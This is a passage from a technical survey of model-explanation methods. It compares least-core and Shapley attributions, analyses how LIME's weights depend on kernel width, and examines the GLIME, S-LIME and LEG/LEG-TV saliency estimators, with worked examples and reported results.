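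The baseline and the complete input always have an underpayment of zero, so including them among the coalitions forces ε to be at least 0. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026) leaves them out, which allows ε to be negative. On Model 1 the constraints are then x₁ ≥ −ε, x₂ ≥ −ε and x₁ + x₂ = 1. The smallest ε is −1/2, and the only solution is 1/2 for each feature. The companion paper, *Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026), keeps ε at 0 or above. Every non-negative split of Model 1's prediction is then optimal, including those that give all the credit to one feature, much as in the tied absolute-error fits. Model 2 has the same unique solution under both rules, 0.4 and −0.3.

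With two features and a negative ε allowed, the least core always equals the Shapley value. Both single-feature constraints then hold with equality, so each feature gets its own value plus half of what the pair adds beyond the sum of their separate values. The methods can differ only with three or more features.

### Handling 2ⁿ constraints

Every constraint requires a query to the black box, so the full program is too large to write down beyond about 25 features. In 2021, Yan and Procaccia proposed drawing a random sample of coalitions and solving the linear program with only those constraints. They wanted to value training data, so their players were training examples and the value of a coalition was the accuracy of a model trained on it. Among tied solutions, they chose the one with the smallest sum of squared payoffs, known as the minimum-norm solution.

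*Improving Cooperative Game Theory-Based Data Valuation via Data Utility Learning* (Wang, Yang and Jia, 2021) restates the guarantee for this method. With enough samples, all but a small share δ of coalitions have an underpayment within a chosen error of the least-core value. The guarantee doesn't limit the underpayment of the rest, so with 20 features and δ = 1%, about 10,000 coalitions could be underpaid by any amount. The required number of samples grows only logarithmically with n, but it also grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest values of a non-empty coalition. That ratio is modest for accuracies, but on Model 1 the smallest value is 0, so the ratio is infinite and no finite sample is large enough for the guarantee to apply.

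Wang and colleagues reduce the number of computationally demanding evaluations by training a small neural network to predict the values of coalitions they have not evaluated. With 15 training examples as the players, they evaluated about 500 of the 32,768 coalitions, and the network's predictions substantially reduced the error in both least-core and Shapley estimates. The same method would work for features, but the payoffs would then partly explain the small network instead of the black box.

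Gemp, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling*, avoid solving a linear program. Their simplest method fixes ε, starts from equal payoffs and visits one coalition at a time. If a coalition's underpayment exceeds ε, the method divides the excess equally among the coalition's members, then moves to the nearest non-negative payoffs with the right total. An outer search finds the smallest ε for which this works. A more elaborate version, the Core Lagrangian, adjusts the payoffs, ε and a penalty for violations together, using small batches of coalitions.

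They tested the Core Lagrangian on weighted voting games with 100 players, in which a coalition has value 1 if its members' combined weight reaches a quota and 0 otherwise. (Model 1 is a game of this kind, with two equal players who must both agree.) With equal running time, the Core Lagrangian generally left smaller underpayments than the sampled linear program on 50,000 test coalitions. The linear program sometimes did better when the quota was near half the expected total weight.

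Both methods require non-negative payoffs, so neither can mark a feature as harmful. On Model 2 the best non-negative payoffs are 0.1 and 0, which leave the first feature's payoff 0.3 too low. The non-negative Shapley regression gave the same misleading numbers. Gemp and colleagues partly avoid the problem through their baseline. For single predictions, they replace missing features with values from the 10% of cases with the lowest predictions, and most features will tend to look helpful against such a baseline.

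On data about house prices, diabetes and breast cancer, least-core scores correlated with Shapley values but ranked the features differently. In two data-valuation tests, removing the training examples that the least core ranked highest damaged the model more than removing Shapley's top examples. In a third test, which used people's votes between language models' answers, the Shapley value identified the critical examples better.

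### Features that harm only the complete picture

Suppose a network was trained on photographs where every dog and some of the cats carry a red marker. In a picture with most of the cat hidden, the marker may raise the score for "cat" because it rules out a bird. Once the whole cat is visible, the same marker lowers the score because it is evidence for a dog. Nagarajan and colleagues call a group of features D a contextual distractor if adding it to all the other features lowers the score by at least some γ > 0. Kera and colleagues require only that D lowers the score by γ in some context.

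A six-feature game from Kera and colleagues shows how the methods treat such features. Four useful features add 6, 8, 12 and 14 to the score, and two distractors add 5 each. A bonus of 60 is added only when all four useful features are present and both distractors are absent. The four useful features alone therefore score 100, while the complete input scores 50.

| Feature | Adds without the bonus | Shapley value | Least core, solver's choice | Least core, minimum norm | Least core, nucleolus |
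|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| Useful 2 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Useful 3 | 12 | 13 | 12 | 17.5 | 19.5 |
| Useful 4 | 14 | 15 | 44 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| Distractor 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 | −10 | −10 |
| Distractor 2 | 5 | 3 | −25 | −10 | −10 |
| Largest underpayment | | 56 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The Shapley value of a distractor is 3. The other five features form 32 coalitions. Adding the distractor raises the value of 31 of them by 5 and lowers the value of the remaining one, the four useful features alone, by 55. In a random order, the features before the distractor are exactly those four one time in 30, so the average change is (29 × 5 − 55)/30 = 3.

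Two constraints determine the least-core value. The useful features must receive at least 100 − ε and the pair of distractors at least 10 − ε, but the total is 50. Therefore 50 ≥ 110 − 2ε, so ε is at least 30. At ε = 30 both constraints hold with equality, so every least-core solution gives the useful features 70 in total and the pair of distractors −20.

However, the division within each group is not fixed. Each distractor can receive anything from −25 to 5, and the solver in the table happened to give one −25 and the other 5, although the two behave identically. A reader would conclude that one is harmless and the other very harmful. Reporting the range for each feature, as suggested for tied fits, would show that the difference is arbitrary.

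A selector is a rule for choosing one solution. The minimum-norm selector spreads the credit as evenly as it can, so it gives all four useful features 17.5, although one adds more than twice as much as another. Like the least core, the nucleolus minimises the largest shortfall in credit, but it then minimises the second largest, the third, and so on until only one solution remains. Here it adds 7.5 to each useful feature's own contribution, which preserves their order.

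No single number per feature, whether −10 or 3, can express how the two distractors act together. Removing one from the complete input lowers the score from 50 to 45, so by that test that distractor helps, but removing both raises the score to 100. The pair is therefore a contextual distractor under the stricter definition, with γ = 50, although neither member is one by itself. The least core's −20 for the pair is at least a sign that something is wrong.

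### The gap theorem

Nagarajan and colleagues prove when an averaging method must give a distractor more credit than the least core does. Their result covers all semivalues, including the Shapley and Banzhaf values. A semivalue is an average of a feature's contributions to coalitions, with weights that depend only on coalition size. The proof treats D as a single player. Let r_j be D's average contribution to coalitions of j other features, and let m be the number of other features. Then r_m is D's contribution to the coalition of all the other features, which is negative for a contextual distractor.

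The semivalue of D is a weighted average of r₀, r₁, …, r_m. The least core can give D at most r_m + ε*, where ε* is the least-core value, by the bound derived earlier. Subtracting one from the other gives

semivalue of D − least-core payoff of D ≥ (semivalue of D − r_m) − ε*.

This holds for every least-core solution, so the choice of selector does not matter. The theorem also assumes that r_j never rises as j grows, so the term in brackets is not negative. Under that assumption, a semivalue that puts more weight on large coalitions gives D less credit, so its gap is smaller.

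In the six-feature game, the pair of distractors adds 10 to any coalition of zero to three useful features and subtracts 50 from the coalition of all four. Its Shapley value as a single player is the average over these five coalition sizes, −2. The theorem guarantees a gap of at least −2 + 50 − 30 = 18, and since the least core gives the pair −20, the gap is exactly 18. However, the pair's Shapley value is negative here, because the distractors get positive Shapley credit only when they count as two players.

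The theorem guarantees less than it seems to, because a harmful D also makes ε* large. Adding the constraints for D and for C, as in the six-feature game, shows that ε* is at least (r₀ − r_m)/2. The guaranteed gap is therefore positive only if the semivalue exceeds the midpoint between D's contributions to the empty and complete inputs. If D's contribution falls steadily as the coalition grows, its Shapley value as a single player equals that midpoint, and the theorem guarantees nothing. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the decline in their own images as nearly linear. The theorem is useful when D helps in most contexts and suddenly becomes harmful when the coalition is nearly complete.

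### Planted markers and natural distractors

To test the idea on images, Nagarajan and colleagues trained two networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, to recognise cats, dogs and birds. They put a red marker on every dog picture, 30% of the cat pictures and none of the bird pictures. They divided each picture into 64 patches and used the cat logit, the network's raw score before it is converted into a probability, as the value of a coalition. For each network, they kept 100 cat pictures in which the marker raised the cat logit when the visible part of the cat was weak evidence and lowered it when that evidence was strong.

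The average credit for a marker patch was:

| Network | Shapley | Banzhaf | Least core |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.220 | 0.076 | 0.041 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.419 | 0.355 | −0.221 |

The least core gives the marker less credit in both cases, but that credit is negative in only one. For ResNet-50, the Banzhaf value, which needs no linear program, removes most of the difference. When the researchers treated the marker as one player and shifted more of the average's weight to nearly complete pictures, the marker received less credit than under the least core for both networks.

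These results don't test the theorem directly. Its proof relies on the constraint for the coalition of everything except the marker, and the experiments had essentially no chance of drawing that coalition. They used 6,400 random coalitions that included each patch with probability one half, so nearly all kept between 20 and 44 of the 64 patches. Whatever lowers the marker's credit in these experiments must therefore come from pictures that are about half visible.

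Kera and colleagues repeated the marker test with ResNet-50 on 100 correctly classified cat pictures that they had not selected for the marker's effect. The marker's average total credit was 0.29 with the Shapley value and −0.26 with the least core, and the selector made almost no difference. In 74 of the pictures, the marker lowered the cat logit of the complete image. The least core gave the marker negative credit in 57 of these, compared with 28 for the Shapley value. But it also did so in 10 of the other 26 pictures, compared with 3 for the Shapley value.

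Comparing the network's output with and without the marker sorts all 100 pictures correctly, because that comparison defines the harm. An analyst who already suspects a region therefore doesn't need the least core, though it might help find regions that nobody suspected.

The other test used natural distractors from Salient ImageNet, a collection of photographs annotated with the visual features that networks rely on. Nagarajan and colleagues started with features that most human annotators judged not to belong to the main object, and kept those that helped in weak contexts and hurt in strong ones. As controls, they took 200 random regions per network that affected the prediction without this reversal.

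| Network | Regions | Shapley credit | Least-core credit | Regions where Shapley gives more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 354 distractors | 2.34 | 1.26 | 82.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 200 controls | 0.61 | 0.84 | 33.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 108 distractors | 2.18 | 1.65 | 80.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 200 controls | 1.81 | 1.96 | 40.5% |

In one photograph of a stove, fire is the distractor. With a large part of the rest of the picture visible, the stove logit is 9.00, and adding the fire lowers it to 7.80. Yet the fire's Shapley value is 3.60 and its least core value is 0.85. Even the least core value is positive, which indicates evidence for a stove, and the average distractor in the table also has a positive least core value. An analyst looking for negative values would miss most of these regions. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest looking instead for a large difference between the two values, which is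 a better sign of a distractor.

The controls show that the least core doesn't simply give less credit to every region. But the researchers chose the distractors and the controls by different criteria, and they warn against reading the contrast as the causal effect of the reversal. The numbers are also for a selected group of regions, not for ImageNet photographs in general.

In a separate check on 100 ImageNet photographs, the largest deficit averaged 0.58 for the least core and 0.69 for the Shapley value. The least core had been computed by minimising the largest deficit over the same coalitions, so the comparison favours it, just as testing any surrogate on its own training samples would.

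### The entropic least core

Computing the nucleolus takes a long series of linear programs. Kera and colleagues approximate it with a single smooth objective, which they call the entropic least core. It replaces the largest underpayment with

η · log Σ exp((v(S) − x(S))/η),

where the sum runs over all M coalitions except the empty and the complete one, and η is a positive number called the temperature. Because the exponential grows so fast, the most underpaid coalitions dominate the sum when η is small. The expression is never below the largest underpayment and never more than η log M above it.

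For every η the objective has exactly one minimum, so there is only one solution to report. The largest underpayment at that minimum is within η log M of the least-core value, and as η approaches zero the payoffs converge to the nucleolus. The algorithm repeatedly raises the payoffs of features that often belong to badly underpaid coalitions and lowers the others, keeping the total fixed. It starts at temperature η = 1 and lowers η in steps to 0.002, starting each step from the previous solution. In the six-feature game, the result matches the nucleolus to the one decimal place shown in the table.

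On games built from a dataset with 16 features, this took 5.4 seconds on average. The series of linear programs hit the one-hour limit in half of its runs and took about 36 minutes in the others. At the final temperature, the gap is guaranteed to be at most 0.002 × log 65,534, or about 0.022, and it was typically about 0.001.

The method still needs the value of every coalition. With 24 features there are nearly 17 million coalitions, and the optimisation alone took 214 seconds on a graphics processor. For the 64 patches of the marker test, Kera and colleagues had to sample coalitions, as others do, and the entropic version did no better there than the ordinary linear program.

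### What sampling loses

A random sample can easily miss harm that shows up in few coalitions. In the six-feature game, only one of the 64 coalitions shows the harm. If the sample leaves it out, the remaining outputs are exactly additive, and the distractors look like two ordinary features that add 5 each.

Kera and colleagues measured the effect on 60 random games of a more general kind. Each game had 10 or 14 features, with as many distractors as useful features. A bonus appears once enough useful features are present, and each distractor removes a different share of it. In the table, "Distractors found" is average precision, which is 1 if every distractor ranks below all the other features. "Harm order" is the share of distractor pairs that the method ranks correctly, with ties counted as errors.

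| Method | Distractors found, all coalitions | Distractors found, 10% sample | Distractors with negative credit, all coalitions | Harm order, all coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.67 | 0.61 | 21% | 1.00 |
| Least core, solver's choice | 0.76 | 0.86 | 26% | 0.37 |
| Least core, minimum norm | 1.00 | 0.89 | 100% | 0.00 |
| Entropic least core | 1.00 | 0.88 | 100% | 0.63 |

When all coalitions are used, the least core finds every distractor if a good selector chooses the solution. Without a selector, it does only slightly better than the Shapley value. Sampling 10% of the coalitions lowers the two good selectors' precision in finding distractors by about a tenth, but their precision in finding useful features stays at 0.96 or higher. The linear program without a selector improves with sampling, and the paper doesn't explain why.

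As Kera and colleagues emphasise, their method orders the distractors by harm better than the minimum-norm selector does. The Shapley value orders them perfectly, so a user could take the signs from the least core and the order from the Shapley value.

The loss is much larger when the harm is concentrated. In another set of games with 14 features, only one of the 16,382 coalitions revealed the harm, and the precision of the minimum-norm selector fell from 1.00 with all the coalitions to 0.11 with a tenth of them. Kera and colleagues leave open how to design a better sampling scheme. An obvious step is to always include the masks that remove one or two features from the complete input. For 64 patches this means 2,080 extra queries, and it would still miss a distractor that covers three patches and does its harm only as a whole.

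### The price of following the worst case

The least core is sensitive to rare harm because a single coalition can determine the answer. Suppose the bonus in the six-feature game were an artefact of the network reacting oddly to the baseline colour in that one picture. Without the bonus, the game is additive and both methods give each distractor 5. The one odd output lowers each distractor's Shapley value from 5 to 3, but lowers its payoff under the minimum-norm least core and the nucleolus from 5 to −10. It also adds 30 to the total credit of the useful features. Such artefacts are a real danger because masked inputs are often unrealistic, so the analyst should inspect the coalitions whose constraints bind before trusting the payoffs.

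The least core is therefore unsuitable for measuring average effects. A distractor in the six-feature game raises the score in 31 of 32 contexts, which its payoff of −10 does not reflect. The least core can also be unsuitable for finding features or examples that do harm everywhere. Kera and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in a training set of emails and tested how well each method ranked the mislabelled emails lowest. Average precision was 0.46 for the Shapley value, 0.27 for both least-core selectors and 0.21 for a random ranking. They point out that a wrong label is not a contextual distractor, because it generally does harm whichever other examples are in the training set.

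On other tasks, the least core did better. The researchers removed the examples that each method valued most from a model's synthetic training data. Average accuracy fell by 3 to 5 percentage points more with the entropic least core's choices than with the Shapley value's. On a dataset of dog and fish images, the advantage was at most 0.6 points. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet identified a practical task that specifically requires finding contextual distractors.

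### The largest box that keeps the class

An older linear program computes how much each feature can change without changing the predicted class. In *Maximally Invariant Data Perturbation as Explanation*, Hara, Ikeno and colleagues (2018) took the idea from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered as little as possible to change a classifier's prediction. They looked instead for the largest set of alterations that leaves the prediction unchanged. Presumably, the less a feature can change without affecting the class, the more important it is.

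Feature i may fall by up to uᵢ and rise by up to vᵢ, so the permitted changes form a box around the input x. The aim is to maximise the total width, Σ(uᵢ + vᵢ), while every point in the box keeps the predicted class c. Each point adds a constraint, so there are infinitely many constraints, and each is complicated if the classifier is.

Hara and colleagues therefore replace the classifier near x with its tangent, in three steps. Let f_c be the score of the predicted class and f_j the score of a rival. The margin is g_j = f_c(x) − f_j(x), and h_j is the gradient of f_j minus the gradient of f_c, which measures how fast each feature helps the rival. After a small change r, the class survives against this rival if h_j · r ≤ g_j. Next, the worst change in the box raises every feature with a positive entry in h_j by vᵢ and lowers every feature with a negative entry by uᵢ. If the class survives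 that change, it survives all the others. The infinitely many constraints thus reduce to one per rival:

Σ h_jᵢvᵢ (over positive entries) + Σ |h_jᵢ|uᵢ (over negative entries) ≤ g_j.

Finally, the tangent is accurate only near x, so no uᵢ or vᵢ may exceed a small bound δ. The objective and constraints are now linear. The score of feature i is 2δ − uᵢ − vᵢ, the amount by which its range falls short of the maximum.

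This program needs gradients, so it usually requires access to the model's internals. With queries alone, an analyst could estimate the gradients by changing one input value slightly at a time, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. The box is also only as reliable as the tangent. Querying some of its corners would show whether the class stays the same, but only at those points.

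### A feature with an effect and a score of zero

The objective adds up the widths, and this causes a more serious problem than the tangent does. Take two features, one rival class, a margin of 1, h = (2, −1) and δ = 1. Lowering the first feature and raising the second are both harmless, so u₁ = 1 and v₂ = 1. The other two directions share the margin:

2v₁ + u₂ ≤ 1.

A unit of v₁ uses 2 units of margin and a unit of u₂ uses only 1, but both add the same amount to the objective. The optimal solution therefore uses the whole margin on the second feature, with u₂ = 1 and v₁ = 0. The scores are 2 − 1 − 0 = 1 for the first feature and 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 for the second.

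Lowering the second feature by 1 uses up the entire margin and brings the two classes level, so its score of zero wrongly suggests that it is irrelevant. Its effect is half as strong as the first feature's, but the scores can't reflect that, because with one rival the program always fills the features one at a time, in an order set by how strongly each affects the margin. Almost every feature then scores either 0 or δ, and at most one needs to fall in between.

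Small changes in the gradient can also reverse the result. With h = (1.01, −1) the scores are 1 and 0, and with h = (0.99, −1) they are 0 and 0.99. With h = (1, −1) there is again a tie, because any two non-negative scores that sum to 1 are optimal.

### The VGG16 test

With many rival classes the constraints overlap and the scores become less extreme, but closely related classes cause a different problem. Two breeds of dog share most of their features, so a small margin between them does little to show what makes the picture a dog. Hara and colleagues let the program violate the constraints by a common amount w, with a penalty of λw in the objective. They also made all the pixels of an 8 × 8 patch share one pair of bounds in each colour channel, which left 2,352 pairs. In a smoothed version, they added constraints from nine slightly noisy copies of the image. All these versions are still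 linear programs.

They tested the method on VGG16, then a standard image network, using 200 photographs of animals and δ = 0.1. They painted the lowest-scoring pixels grey and counted how often the predicted class changed. Few predictions changed even with half the pixels grey, and the method did better on this test than the seven alternatives, which included Integrated Gradients. In one example it highlighted the whole body of a bear, while the other methods highlighted only the head.

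The comparison may favour the method, since most of the alternatives scored individual pixels. Greying out scattered pixels leaves a speckled picture, which can confuse a network more than greying out whole patches. The test also changed pixels by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, five times the largest change the linear program allowed. The method's success therefore shows that its scores picked out useful regions of these photographs, but not that the class stays the same throughout the computed box.

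## What is proved about convergence, sampling and stability

Leaving out nine tenths of the coalitions made the least core worse at picking out harmful features. Any explanation based on randomly drawn perturbations carries a similar risk, since a second run draws different perturbations and can give different weights. Statisticians treat such weights as estimates and ask what fixed values they approach as the number of queries grows, how fast they converge, and how much they vary between runs.

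Model 1 shows three kinds of error, and more queries reduce only the first, sampling noise. If the analyst draws n masks at random and fits the surrogate by least squares with equal sample weights, both of the surrogate's weights scatter around 0.5 with a typical error of 1/(2√n), which is 0.05 for 100 queries and 0.005 for 10,000. The second is approximation error. The surrogate's outputs are wrong by about 0.25 on every mask because no additive formula matches Model 1. The third is a bad target, which means the surrogate's weights converge to values that don't answer the user's question. Those values depend on choices the analyst makes before drawing any masks. For example, with a kernel that multiplies the sample weight by 0.1 for each removed feature, the surrogate's weights converge to 0.91 instead of 0.5.

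Sampling noise and approximation error are linked, though. Model 2 has no sampling noise under least squares, because an additive surrogate fits it exactly. When the black box is deterministic, a least-squares fit varies between runs only because the surrogate misses different samples by different amounts. (The weights also need a unique optimum to settle at, which the absolute-error program lacks on Model 1.)

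### What LIME's weights converge to

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, derived the limit of LIME's weights for tabular data and a linear black box, f(x) = a₁x₁ + … + a_dx_d + b. A linear surrogate should do well in this case, so if it fails here, it may also fail in harder cases. They used the LIME package's quartile bins, so a column's mask entry is 1 if the perturbed value stays in the same bin as the original value. They drew the perturbations from a normal distribution and gave each a sample weight of exp(−D²/(2ν²)), where D is its distance from the explained input and ν is the kernel width.

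The formula in the paper is long, but it has a simple meaning. Because the columns are independent, the limiting weight of column j is

wⱼ = aⱼ · (average of xⱼ inside the bin − average of xⱼ outside it),

where both averages use the sample weights. If the black box ignores a column, aⱼ is 0 and so is the limit. The estimated weights approach their limits at a rate of 1/√n.

The bracket differs from column to column, so the sizes of the weights can be a misleading guide to the strength of the effects. Garreau and von Luxburg tested the black box 10x₁ − 10x₂ on data with ten columns. At a width of 1, the weights of the first two columns were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two effects are equally strong. At a width of 0.53, the second weight vanished.

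A single column is enough to show why. Let the black box be 10x, let the column have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the value to explain be 0.5, whose bin runs from 0 to 0.67. The formula then gives:

| Kernel width ν | Average inside the bin | Average outside | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| no kernel | 0.32 | −0.11 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 1.3 |
| 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.46 | −1.1 |
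| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.71 | −3.0 |

With a wide kernel, the samples outside the bin are lower on average, so being in the bin appears to raise the output. With a narrow kernel, the outside samples that still count lie mostly just above 0.67, so being in the bin appears to lower it. At a width of 0.69 the two effects cancel. The black box increases with x everywhere, yet the analyst can get a positive, zero or negative weight by changing the width, and drawing more samples will not reveal the problem. A width that cancels the effect exists whenever the middle of the bin lies between the column's mean and the value being explained.

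The surrogate also gets the prediction wrong. At a width of 1, it outputs 3.3 for this input instead of 5, because a mask records only whether the value is in the bin, not where in the bin it lies. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that an error of this kind generally remains in the limit.

The LIME package avoids the cancellation for linear black boxes, because it measures distance between masks instead of between values. A kernel that depends only on masks treats all values outside the bin alike, so the width does not affect either average. The two distances therefore differ here, although Garreau and von Luxburg describe them as behaving in the same way. Their follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analyses the default version, which uses masks. For linear black boxes, the weights are again proportional to the coefficients, and unused columns get zero weight. For black boxes that divide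 the inputs into rectangular regions with one output each, as decision trees do, they found artefacts that can mislead the reader.

Similar results exist for text and images. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* gives a closed form for the weights in the limit of many samples and shows that LIME is linear in the model, so the limiting weights for an average of several classifiers are the averages of their separate weights. *What does LIME really see in images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) finds that if the black box is smooth, a superpixel's weight resembles the sum of its pixels' Integrated Gradients values.

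### When the kernel is too narrow

Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found in *S-LIME* that narrowing LIME's kernel, which should make an explanation more local and hence more accurate, can leave no explanation at all. When they used LIME with a kernel width of 0.1 to explain a random forest trained on tabular wine data, it gave every feature a weight of zero. LIME draws its perturbations without regard to the kernel width and applies the sample weights afterwards. With a very narrow kernel, nearly all the sample weight therefore falls on the explained input itself, and a single point can't determine a slope.

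*Glime* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) traces the zeros to the ridge penalty that LIME adds to the squared error. The tiny sample weights shrink the error term but not the penalty. Least squares alone would not produce zeros, since Model 1's weights approach 1 and 1 as the kernel narrows. LIME's kernel multiplies the sample weight by q = exp(−1/σ²) for each removed feature. In Model 2, with 5,000 masks (about 1,250 of each kind) and a penalty of 1 on the squared weights, the fit multiplies both true weights by 1250q/(1250q + 1).

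| Kernel width σ | q | Model 2's fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.399, −0.299 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.383, −0.287 |
| 0.25 | 0.0000001 | 0.00006, −0.00004 |

At a width of 0.25, the default for images, the analyst would need about 320 million masks to recover 90% of each weight. The number needed rises with the number of features. With 20 superpixels, a mask that removes half of them has a sample weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, and only about one mask in 50,000 removes at most one.

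The sample weights depend heavily on the choice of distance. Tan and colleagues use Euclidean distance. With cosine distance, which is common for text, and the same kernel width, a mask that keeps half the features has a weight of about 0.25, however many features there are.

An experiment on 100 ImageNet photographs measured the instability of LIME's explanations of ResNet-18. It ran LIME with ten random seeds on each photograph and compared the 20 highest-ranked superpixels using the Jaccard index (the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one). At a kernel width of 0.25, the index was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, so two lists of 20 shared about 11 superpixels.

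Tan and colleagues' remedy, GLIME-Binomial, draws masks with probabilities proportional to their LIME sample weights, then weights them equally, and it has the same limit as LIME. For a narrow kernel and d features, this change in sampling makes the error term about 2ᵈ times larger relative to the penalty, or about a million times larger for 20 superpixels. They also prove that a number of samples of order d⁵e^(4/σ²) is enough for GLIME-Binomial, compared with d⁹2^(8d)e^(8/σ²) for LIME. Both are upper bounds on the number needed, so comparing them doesn't prove the paper's conclusion that LIME needs exponentially more samples. With a kernel width σ of 0.25 and 20 superpixels, even the GLIME-Binomial bound exceeds 10³⁴.

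In the experiments, GLIME-Binomial gave stable explanations with only 200 to 400 samples at that width. This result needs checking because, under the paper's formula, GLIME-Binomial would remove each superpixel with a probability of about one in nine million, so all 400 samples would almost certainly be the original photograph. If the code follows the formula, the explanations may agree only because the samples contain no information. A second version, GLIME-Gauss, was also stable with the same number of samples, and it avoids this problem by adding random noise to the input.

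Gaudel and colleagues also draw the samples near the input. Their method, S-LIME, fades each superpixel towards black by a random fraction of at most σ instead of removing it, and adds normal noise to the columns of a table. For a smooth black box, the weights then approach the gradient as σ shrinks. (An unrelated method, Stabilized-LIME, also goes by S-LIME. Knab and colleagues describe it as estimating how many samples a stable explanation needs.) The researchers chose the width with the best average R² for each method:

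| Black box | Data | LIME's R² | S-LIME's R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Recidivism records | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| ResNet | FordA time series | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| AlexNet | CIFAR-10 images | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| VGG16 | MNIST digits | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Random forest | Recidivism records | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A high R² is easy to reach in a small enough neighbourhood, because any smooth function is nearly linear there. Recall, the share of the features used by the model that an explanation includes, is better evidence. For the logistic regression on recidivism records, S-LIME's explanations included all the features the model used, while LIME's included 52%.

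S-LIME is of little use for decision trees and random forests. Their outputs are constant between jumps, so a narrow neighbourhood gives weights of zero. S-LIME can't handle text either, since a word can't be partly present. The best neighbourhood width also varies between inputs. For three inputs to the same ResNet, it was 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02.

### LEG: choosing the target first

LIME's users had the procedure before anyone had worked out what it estimates. Luo, Barut and Jin (2021), in *Statistically Consistent Saliency Estimation*, start with a definition and then look for an efficient way to estimate it. Their quantity is the linearly estimated gradient, or LEG. Let x₀ be the image to explain and z random noise with mean zero. The LEG is the list of pixel weights g that minimises the expected squared error

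E[(f(x₀ + z) − f(x₀) − g·z)²].

It is the best linear approximation to the black box under the chosen noise, among those that match the prediction at x₀ exactly. Setting the derivative to zero gives the closed form

g = Σ⁻¹ E[(f(x₀ + z) − f(x₀)) z],

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. The analyst knows Σ from having chosen the noise, and can estimate the expectation by averaging over n noisy copies of the image.

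The LEG depends on the noise as well as on the black box. Suppose the output jumps from 0 to 1 when one pixel becomes brighter by 0.1. The gradient at the original image is zero. With normally distributed noise, the LEG is 0.00007 at a standard deviation of 0.02, 1.1 at 0.05, 2.4 at 0.1 and 0.8 at 0.5. Each value is correct for its noise, so a published map of pixel weights means little unless the noise is published with it.

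The error of the simple average shrinks slowly, like √(p/n) for p pixels and n queries. Unlike least squares, the average has sampling error even when the black box is exactly linear, because the sample covariance of the noise differs from Σ. For a linear black box and independent noise, the typical relative error of the whole map is √((p + 1)/n). This is 28% for 784 pixels and 10,000 queries, whereas ordinary least squares would recover the same black box exactly from 784 queries.

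### LEG-TV and its theorem

Luo and colleagues reduce the noise by assuming that important pixels form a few connected regions. Their second estimator, LEG-TV, looks for the map with the smallest total variation, which is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring weights. It searches only a confidence set, the maps that come close to satisfying the closed form. Let c be the average of (f(x₀ + z) − f(x₀))z over the samples, and let D be the matrix that turns a map into its list of neighbour differences. The problem is

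minimise ‖Dg‖₁ subject to ‖D⁺ᵀ(c − Σg)‖_∞ ≤ L.

‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖·‖_∞ is the largest absolute value. D⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of D, and its transpose converts the mismatch at each pixel into a mismatch for each pair of neighbouring pixels. Bounding each absolute value with linear inequalities turns the problem into a linear program. For a 28 × 28 image, the program has 2,296 unknowns and 6,048 inequalities, and a commercial solver found the solution in less than three seconds.

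The program uses only the average c from the queries. An owner who doesn't want outsiders to query the model could therefore compute c privately and release it with the prediction.

If L is large enough, the confidence set contains the true LEG with high probability. The program's solution is also in that set and has no more total variation than the true map. From this, Luo and colleagues prove that the two maps are close, apart from a constant added to every weight, and that LEG-TV converges to the LEG as n grows. Ignoring logarithms, they find that the number of queries needed is of order s√p, where s is the number of neighbouring pairs whose weights differ in the true map.

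The theorem assumes that the noise varies by at least a minimum amount, κ, along every possible error in the map whose changes are concentrated on a few borders between pixels. If the noise never varied along one of these errors, no number of queries could detect that error. The bound is inversely proportional to κ.

Ignoring constants, the theorem guarantees a saving over the simple average only if s is less than √p, which is 28 for a 28 × 28 image. A uniform square of 10 × 10 important pixels in such an image has 40 border pairs, so s√p is 1,120, compared with 784 for the simple average. The theorem's bound is also inversely proportional to the smallest positive singular value of D, a factor that the order s√p omits. This value is about 0.11 for a 28 × 28 grid and 0.014 for a 224 × 224 grid.

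To make κ as large as possible, Luo and colleagues use noise that creates sharp contrasts, with a correlation of about −1/4 between neighbouring pixels. They point out that this changes the LEG as well as the speed of convergence. Unless the black box is linear near the image, the new noise produces a different map, and faster convergence doesn't make that map more useful.

They also found the theorem's value of L too conservative in many cases. In practice, they set L to 0.1 or 0.3 times the smallest value that makes the map completely flat, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the maps in their experiments.

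### The masking test on VGG-19

Luo and colleagues tested both estimators on 500 ImageNet images with the network VGG-19. They masked the pixels that each method ranked highest and recorded the share of the image they had to mask before the predicted class changed; a smaller share is better. They masked pixels in four ways: shifting each pixel's intensity by 100 in the direction given by the sign of its weight, painting it black, painting it the image's mean colour, and replacing it with random noise. Every method used 6,000 queries except GradCAM, which needs access to the network's internals.

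| Method | Shift by 100 | Black | Mean colour | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEG | 0.163 | 0.062 | 0.118 | 0.069 |
| LEG-TV | 0.170 | 0.056 | 0.116 | 0.068 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.251 | 0.059 | 0.074 | 0.060 |
| LIME | 0.269 | 0.111 | 0.161 | 0.084 |
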